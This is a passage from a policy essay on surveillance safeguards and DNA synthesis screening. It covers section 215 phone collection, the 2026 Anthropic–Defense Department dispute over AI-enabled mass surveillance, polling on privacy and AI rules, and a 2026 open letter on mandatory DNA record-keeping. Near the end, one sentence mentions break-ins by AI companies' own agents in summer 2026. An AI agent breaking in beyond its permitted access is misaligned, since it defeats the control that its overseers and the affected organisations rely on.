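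The phone programme probably widened mainly because its terms were defined broadly. Once "relevant" could mean any record that might one day matter, it excluded almost nothing. "Flagged order" and "unresolved concern" could be interpreted broadly in a similar way if NIST does not define them tightly. Singapore's list of seven crimes is much harder to expand through interpretation.

Secrecy mainly affects how long an expansion lasts. Singapore debated its new law about a month after learning of the police power, whereas bulk phone collection under section 215 continued for seven years before the leak and two years after it. Some biosecurity details must stay secret, such as why a particular sequence is dangerous, but the names of the agencies that search the records and their legal reasons for doing so rarely need to.

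### AI and the cost of reading the records

For most of this history, officials could not read all the records they held. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst needs ten hours to profile one person from travel, phone and purchase records. Profiling a million people would take about 5,500 working years. If AI software could do the job for a dollar per person, it would cost $1 million. Such a fall in cost could turn unused records into a means of surveillance without anyone collecting new data.

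This prospect was part of a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

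Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the company's case in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but he argued that AI can automatically combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, supported him in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and argued that existing law gives too little protection against this.

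The department's spokesman said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But The Decoder, citing the New York Times and the Atlantic, reported that the talks broke down partly because the department wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data on Americans. Both accounts could be true if officials do not consider analysing lawfully purchased data to be surveillance.

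The department's best argument is that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to use lawful tools. A company that can veto one use could later veto another for worse reasons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sided with Anthropic but also disliked leaving the decision to a contract. The foundation's analyst Matthew Guariglia argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Congress should protect privacy by law.

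When Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. In August 2026 the California court held that this was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism. *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, a separate designation under a different law. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build restrictions into Claude. On 18 November, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed Anthropic's request for the full appeals court to rehear the case.

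These rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier, so they do not settle how it may analyse Americans' data. The dispute also does not show that the department used Claude for mass surveillance. Anthropic could not directly see how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The claim that AI makes such analysis much cheaper is plausible, but it comes from interested parties and nobody in the dispute published a measurement.

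If the claim is right, it strengthens the case for deleting DNA and compute records early. Software could combine eight years of gene orders with purchased location data, publications and travel records to give every pathogen researcher in the country a risk score. No agency is known to have proposed this, but supporters of long retention can no longer count on the work involved being an obstacle, as it would have been a few years ago.

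### What the safeguards achieved

**Purpose limits** worked in Singapore once parliament listed a few permitted uses and attached criminal penalties. The government's earlier assurance failed because an existing law overrode it. Anthropic's contract was also a weak limit, since the customer could demand new terms and punish a refusal. A purpose limit on DNA records should therefore be in a statute that expressly overrides general police powers.

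**Court approval** had mixed results. The secret court that authorised bulk phone collection normally heard only from the government, and it accepted a reading of "relevant" that the oversight board later rejected. The judge in Kurtz's case heard both sides in public and dismissed the charges, but only after four years. A warrant for records of past DNA orders would give more protection if it had to name a particular customer or a narrowly defined set of sequences, and if someone could argue against broad requests.

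**Expiry dates** can lead legislators to rein in a monitoring power if they know how it is being used. Congress renewed section 215 in 2011, when many members knew little about the bulk programme. By the next deadline, in 2015, members had learned about the programme from the leak and the oversight board's report, and they replaced it with a smaller one. The authority for the smaller programme lapsed in March 2020, after the NSA had stopped using it. The Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties have no general expiry date, so Congress never has to decide whether their benefits justify continuing them. An expiry date for the DNA archive would be most useful if officials had to publish evidence of the archive's value before the vote.

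**Independent review** produced the best evidence in any of these cases, but it could not compel anyone to act. The board's chairman, David Medine, presented its findings to a House committee in February 2014 (Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine*). A year later, Common Dreams (2015) reported that the board's main recommendation was still "not implemented". Such a body is also easy to weaken. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it too few members to start new work.

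**Notice** lets people correct mistakes, but most people in these cases never got it. Banks do not tell customers about the reports filed on them, and phone users had no way to know that an analyst had searched their records. Kurtz, by contrast, knew what the government accused him of and could fight it. Telling a suspected attacker about an open investigation would be foolish, but that reason for secrecy no longer applies once a reviewer has cleared a virologist. The supplier could then tell her that it had reported her order, and why.

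**Public statistics** cost little to publish and can show early on that a monitoring power is being used beyond its purpose. Singapore's minister could say how many times the police had used contact-tracing data, so the public could have noticed an increase. American agencies could not give a comparable account of how they used bank reports. For DNA orders, the government could publish how many customers suppliers reported, how many of those reports led to an investigation, and which agencies searched old records for which kinds of crime. Congress could then ask about any rise in searches unrelated to biosecurity.

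## How opinion on privacy and protection has shifted

Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in June 2015, when the public concern about civil liberties behind the reform was already fading. In July 2013, just after the Snowden leak, more Americans thought anti-terrorism policies restricted civil liberties too much than thought they protected the country too little. By January 2015, more thought the policies protected the country too little. Scientists, companies and governments have also changed position since 2001, but often at different times and for different reasons.

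### The public after September 2001

A few weeks after the attacks of September 2001, 55% of Americans thought the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to fight terrorism. Pew Research Center's *Eight Years After 9/11, Fewer See Need to Sacrifice Liberties for Safety* (2009) reports that the share had fallen to 40% in January 2007 and 27% in 2009. It was back at 40% in August 2011, according to Heimlich's *Ten Years After 9/11* (2011).

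Even right after the attacks, most respondents in a Pew study that month objected to more government monitoring of personal calls and emails, according to Government Technology's *Americans Still Guard Telephone, E-Mail Privacy*. Ten years later, Americans largely accepted cameras in public places but still disliked officials reading their email, according to an Associated Press report relayed by Dissent (2011) in *OK to trade some freedoms to fight terrorism*.

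Pollsters got very different answers in 2011 depending on how they asked. While 40% of Americans told Pew that giving up civil liberties was necessary, only about 25% told USA Today and Gallup that they would give up their "basic civil liberties" for security, according to Newser's *One in Four Would Trade Rights for Security*. AP-NORC's *Civil liberties and security* (2021) found that nearly two-thirds had been willing in 2011 to sacrifice rights and freedoms to protect the country from terrorism. Because wording affects the answers this much, only polls that repeat the same question can show whether opinion has changed.

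Pollsters have repeatedly asked whether people worry more that anti-terrorism measures restrict ordinary people's civil liberties too much ("too far") or protect the country too little ("not far enough"). The figures below come from Pew Research Center's *Few See Adequate Limits on NSA Surveillance Program* (2013), Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about NSA surveillance, national security and privacy*, Benton Institute's *Americans feel the tensions between privacy and security concerns* and, for 2017, PollingReport.

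| Date | Pollster | Too far | Not far enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Pew | 29% | 49% |
| October 2010 | Pew | 32% | 47% |
| July 2013 | Pew (1,480 adults) | 47% | 35% |
| January 2015 | Pew | 37% | 49% |
| December 2015 | Pew | 28% | 56% |
| February 2017 | Quinnipiac (1,323 registered voters) | 52% | 38% |

The December 2015 survey followed terrorist attacks in Paris and San Bernardino. The 2017 survey came a month after a new president took office, and part of the jump may be due to the change of pollster and sample. Even so, the swings are so large and quick that they look more like reactions to whichever danger had most recently been in the news than changes in people's basic values.

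The 2013 survey also found that 50% approved of the NSA programme and 44% disapproved. Approval was 75% among people who thought the courts set adequate limits on the data collection and 36% among those who thought the limits inadequate. Pew Research Center also found that 70% of the public believed the government used the data for purposes other than investigating terrorism, which is another form of the worry about function creep.

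The survey can't show whether better limits would win people over, because support may have come before confidence in the limits. Someone who already likes a programme may assume that the courts keep it under control.

AP-NORC surveyed 1,729 adults in August 2021, during the pandemic, and found that 54% thought it was sometimes necessary to give up rights and freedoms to fight terrorism, about the same as in 2015, while 44% thought it was never necessary. Because the question was about terrorism, the results are weak evidence of opinion on contact tracing or other health monitoring. Democrats' views had barely changed since 2011, but the share of Republicans who thought the sacrifice was sometimes necessary fell from 69% in 2011 to 62% in 2015 and 46% in 2021.

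### Polls on AI oversight, and the missing polls on DNA

Recent polls show that large majorities support AI safety rules. The table compares results from *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall), Balara (2025), *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) and *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026).

| Poll | Sample | The choice | Result |
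|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Registered voters | Develop AI carefully, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | 65% to 22% |
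| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Support or oppose independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% to 11% |

These questions differ too much to show whether support rose between 2025 and 2026. The AI Policy Institute alone asked about federal oversight in eight ways and got support ranging from 59% to 78%. It weighted the results to match the electorate, but it recruited respondents from online panels that people choose to join, which are less reliable than random samples.

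Opinion also depends on the alternative offered, and people seem to like a regulated middle course when they are given that option. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative included safety rules.

Verasight's 89% probably overstates how settled opinion is, because its published results for that question include no "not sure" answers. In the same survey, 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion on whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety.

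People also want oversight but have little trust in the government to provide it. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center (2026). By February 2026, Democrats had become the more sceptical party, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The presidency had changed parties in between, so many people may be judging the current government rather than regulation itself.

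The bigger problem is that none of the results in the table measures opinion on privacy. A voter can want independent experts to test a model and still object to a cloud company keeping an investor's home address. Support for AI rules may also reflect dislike of the technology. In a survey of 3,152 adults in June 2026, Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) found that trust in AI was low and had hardly changed. Some of the worry is about jobs rather than mass harm. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 41% of workers feared losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

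There seems to be no national poll on DNA screening, so claims that the public supports or opposes it are guesses. Hart Research Associates (2013) asked 804 American adults about synthetic biology and the bodies that oversee new technologies. The UK government's *Engineering biology public trust survey findings* (2024) reports a survey of 3,000 adults about applications of engineering biology. A poll for Defend Forgotten America, reported by Lucas (2026) in *Less Than 1 in 10 Say the US Is Fully Prepared*, found that only 9% of Americans thought the country extremely prepared for a biological threat. That suggests people might welcome screening, but nobody asked them whether a supplier should keep records of a scientist's order for eight years.

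### DNA companies wanted rules earlier than it seems

DNA companies' position on regulation seems to have changed less in the history given by Epstein and colleagues than in the usual account, which says the companies regulated themselves in 2009 and asked for binding law in 2026.

After the attacks of 2001, the supplier Blue Heron Biotech agreed to try screening software called Blackwatch. The software compared orders with its own database of dangerous genomes, so Blue Heron did not have to send customers' sequences to an outside database. So at least one company was already trying to protect its customers' secrets while screening their orders.

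In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed screening all DNA orders, licensing synthesis machines, and setting up a clearinghouse that would look for related orders at other suppliers and alert the police to suspicious ones. That year Congress made it a crime to make the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison. The law arguably covered the related virus used in the vaccine, and suppliers feared that an ordinary order could make them accomplices to a felony.

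In June 2006, a reporter for the *Guardian* had a 78-letter fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. That summer, seven companies formed a consortium to make misuse less likely and to lobby for sensible regulation to be in place before anything went wrong. In December, a federal advisory board recommended mandatory screening standards. The officials who took up its report preferred voluntary guidance, which was easier to update and needed no new regulator.

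The DNA synthesis industry regulated itself partly because the government chose not to. In 2009, under pressure from competition, two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed an automatic check with no human experts, which was cheaper and faster but less thorough. They withdrew the proposal after criticism, and that November they and three other firms founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

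In 2017, DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall noted questions about whether voluntary screening was still feasible and effective in *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited*. Twist and Ginkgo, two large biotechnology companies, later endorsed screening bills, according to Mehta and Hopkins.

The companies have therefore wanted clear rules for about 20 years. More recently, they have also demanded that the rules bind every competitor, so that firms like Gammack's Ansa do not lose sales to suppliers that skip screening. The AEI article adds that suppliers want to prevent misuse that could lead to much harsher regulation, and that mandatory screening would give compliant companies an advantage over foreign rivals that refuse to comply.

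A commercial motive does not make the request wrong. But a company that already pays for screening would want its rivals to pay too, whether or not screening works, so its support is weak evidence that screening works. The more serious risk is regulatory capture by the biggest suppliers. Hovde, Weathers and Franz argue in *Competitive Compliance* (2026) that uniform standards would prevent this, and cite a British analysis estimating that screening yields about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Any such estimate depends heavily on how likely an attack is, which nobody knows.

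Companies' interests also differ from their customers'. Gammack complains that deciding who has a legitimate reason to order a sequence of concern can involve subjective judgement, and he wants objective, auditable standards. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that some commenters on the revised federal guidance went further and suggested that the government screen customers in advance or keep lists of approved and restricted ones. That would spare suppliers some awkward decisions, but it would also give the government a register of scientists who work with dangerous sequences.

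### The open letter of June 2026

On 3 June 2026, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation published an open letter asking Congress to make DNA screening and record-keeping mandatory. The foundation's page lists 68 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, the Nobel laureate David Baker, and former national security officials. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, also signed.

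Eight signatories work for only three DNA manufacturers, Twist, Ansa and ATUM, although one of the eight also chairs the board of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. In 2009 ATUM, then called DNA2.0, wanted the cheaper automatic check.

The signatories' case for screening rests only partly on AI. They point out that scientists and governments recognised the danger decades ago, and that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. But they concede that the evidence on what this means for present-day threats is "genuinely mixed", and rely instead on how fast the systems are improving.

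This is a fair argument for a precaution that imposes little burden. Answering questions about an experiment is not the same as carrying it out, but a government that waits for proof of the danger might not get it until there is an attack. But the argument weakens as the precaution becomes more intrusive, and the two precautions proposed in the letter are quite different in kind.

One safeguard is to check the sequence and the customer before shipping a DNA order. The other is to record orders and sequence data so that investigators can trace a threat that got past the check. The signatories note that these records would help with sequences that look harmless on their own, such as the parts of a split order. They also claim, without offering evidence, that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know it can be traced. That is plausible for someone who fears arrest but much less so for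 someone prepared to die.

The letter does not contain the word "privacy". Its only limit on the use of the records is that they should support "legitimate biosecurity investigations". It sets no retention period and does not require a warrant, a way for customers to correct mistakes, or protection against other agencies that want the data. All of these issues were unsettled when the signatories wrote, and several still are.

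The signatories endorsed keeping records in principle. Their letter is evidence of agreement on that principle, but not on the conditions, which are the subject of the hardest disagreements. The letter is too short to include the detail of a statute, and the signatories may care about issues it doesn't mention. One of them, Martin Hellman, helped invent the public-key cryptography that protects private messages today.

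Improve the News' *AI CEOs Back DNA Rules to Limit AI-Aided Bioweapons Risk* (2026) raises the question of whether the proposal is a "power grab by AI giants to crush competition". This seems unlikely for DNA screening, since the AI companies do not sell DNA and the rules would not keep anyone from building a rival model. It is more plausible that the companies want to avoid blame if a chatbot helps someone design a pathogen. A DNA supplier that stops the order also protects the chatbot's maker from blame, and the supplier pays for the check.

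### Scientists and civil-liberties groups

Scientists do not share a single position, so their opinion has not shifted as a whole. At a synthetic biology conference in Berkeley in May 2006, some participants proposed that suppliers screen orders and report suspicious ones to the police, but attendees never voted on the proposal. Twenty years later, well-known biologists signed the open letter, while scientific societies protested against the suspension of research grants. These positions are compatible, because a virologist may accept software checks on her order and still object when officials stop her experiment.

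Some experts now want to know more about customers, which would reduce customers' privacy. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Edward You, who represented the FBI in the work on the 2010 guidance, writes that the group was good at working out what people were ordering but did much less to understand their intent. He would now bring in people who know about logistics and relations between customers and vendors. They might well notice suspicious behaviour that biologists miss, but judging intent takes more personal information than matching a sequence.

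Civil-liberties groups appear to have changed least. In 2013 the ACLU of Massachusetts welcomed the Pew result in *For the first time, Americans are more worried about civil liberties losses* and asked whether Congress was listening. In 2026 the national ACLU backed Anthropic's refusal to permit mass surveillance of Americans. The technology had changed from phone records to AI that combines purchased data, but they still objected to government access to information about people not suspected of wrongdoing.

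None of this is opposition to DNA screening. No signatory of the open letter represents a civil-liberties group, but the organisers may not have asked any, or the groups may have declined or had other priorities. It would be very useful to hear these groups' views on stored DNA orders before Congress votes.

### AI executives and the White House

American policy on AI oversight reversed in January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order and its requirement to report large training runs. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks have all argued that regulation could make the United States lose its lead. Swartz also reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters his firm surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even when the question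 mentioned that risk.

Republicans have not always followed Trump. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a measure limiting state AI laws from a budget bill. Seventeen Republican governors had publicly opposed the measure, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*.

Policy on biology has changed much less. Trump asked for stricter enforcement of DNA screening even after revoking the order behind the original framework. His administration has since tightened checks on foreign users of AI chips too. It has been most willing to impose duties that guard against pathogens or foreign rivals, and most reluctant to impose them on American AI companies.

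Meanwhile some people in those companies moved the other way. In July 2026 employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and called for coordination on the pace of progress and for global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Axios reported Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Two weeks later Trump signed the voluntary accord with six companies.

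The leading companies could benefit from an agreed pace because a rival that slows down with them is less likely to overtake them. In a Verasight survey, 43% of Americans thought the rules that AI companies propose for their own industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public. Another third were unsure. However, letting critics read internal records is burdensome for the companies, which suggests that they are not only seeking an advantage.

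The executives' statements are also weak evidence of opinion on privacy. Outside evaluators examine a few companies that chose to build powerful systems. An executive can welcome these evaluators without having any view on how long a cloud provider should keep its customers' details.

### Values, danger or narrow checks

People can come to accept monitoring because they care less about privacy, because they think the danger has grown, or because they believe the checks can stay narrow. There is little sign that people care less about privacy. In 2014, 74% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they should not have to give up privacy and freedom to be safe from terrorism, up from 60% in 2004. Yet within a year, more Americans worried about too little protection than about lost liberties. Many people seem to have valued both privacy and protection all along, and to answer according to which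 one the question or the news brings to mind.

A higher estimate of the danger explains more of the change among experts and officials. Mehta and Hopkins count 3 federal actions on DNA screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022. They attribute the increase partly to the pandemic and to fears that AI will make biological weapons easier to build. For AI companies, the break-ins by their own agents in the summer of 2026 made one danger much less hypothetical. But the employees' letter came out in the same month as the worst of them, so the break-ins may have had little influence on it.

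Belief in narrow checks also matters, but it is not new. In 2006 the federal advisory board chose the ordering of synthetic DNA as the point to intervene, and the companies were already screening. Better cryptography may have made the idea easier to defend, but the 2026 signatories did not mention cryptography. They argued on grounds of convenience, calling screening one of the "least disruptive" measures available.

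Pollsters could test these explanations fairly easily. They could describe the same DNA check to everyone, then tell one randomly chosen group that suppliers delete cleared orders after six months, and another that suppliers keep them for eight years and that the police may ask for them. If support were much lower in the second group, legislators would know that the public's consent depended on the limits. If support were about the same in both, civil-liberties groups would still have to persuade the public that the limits matter.
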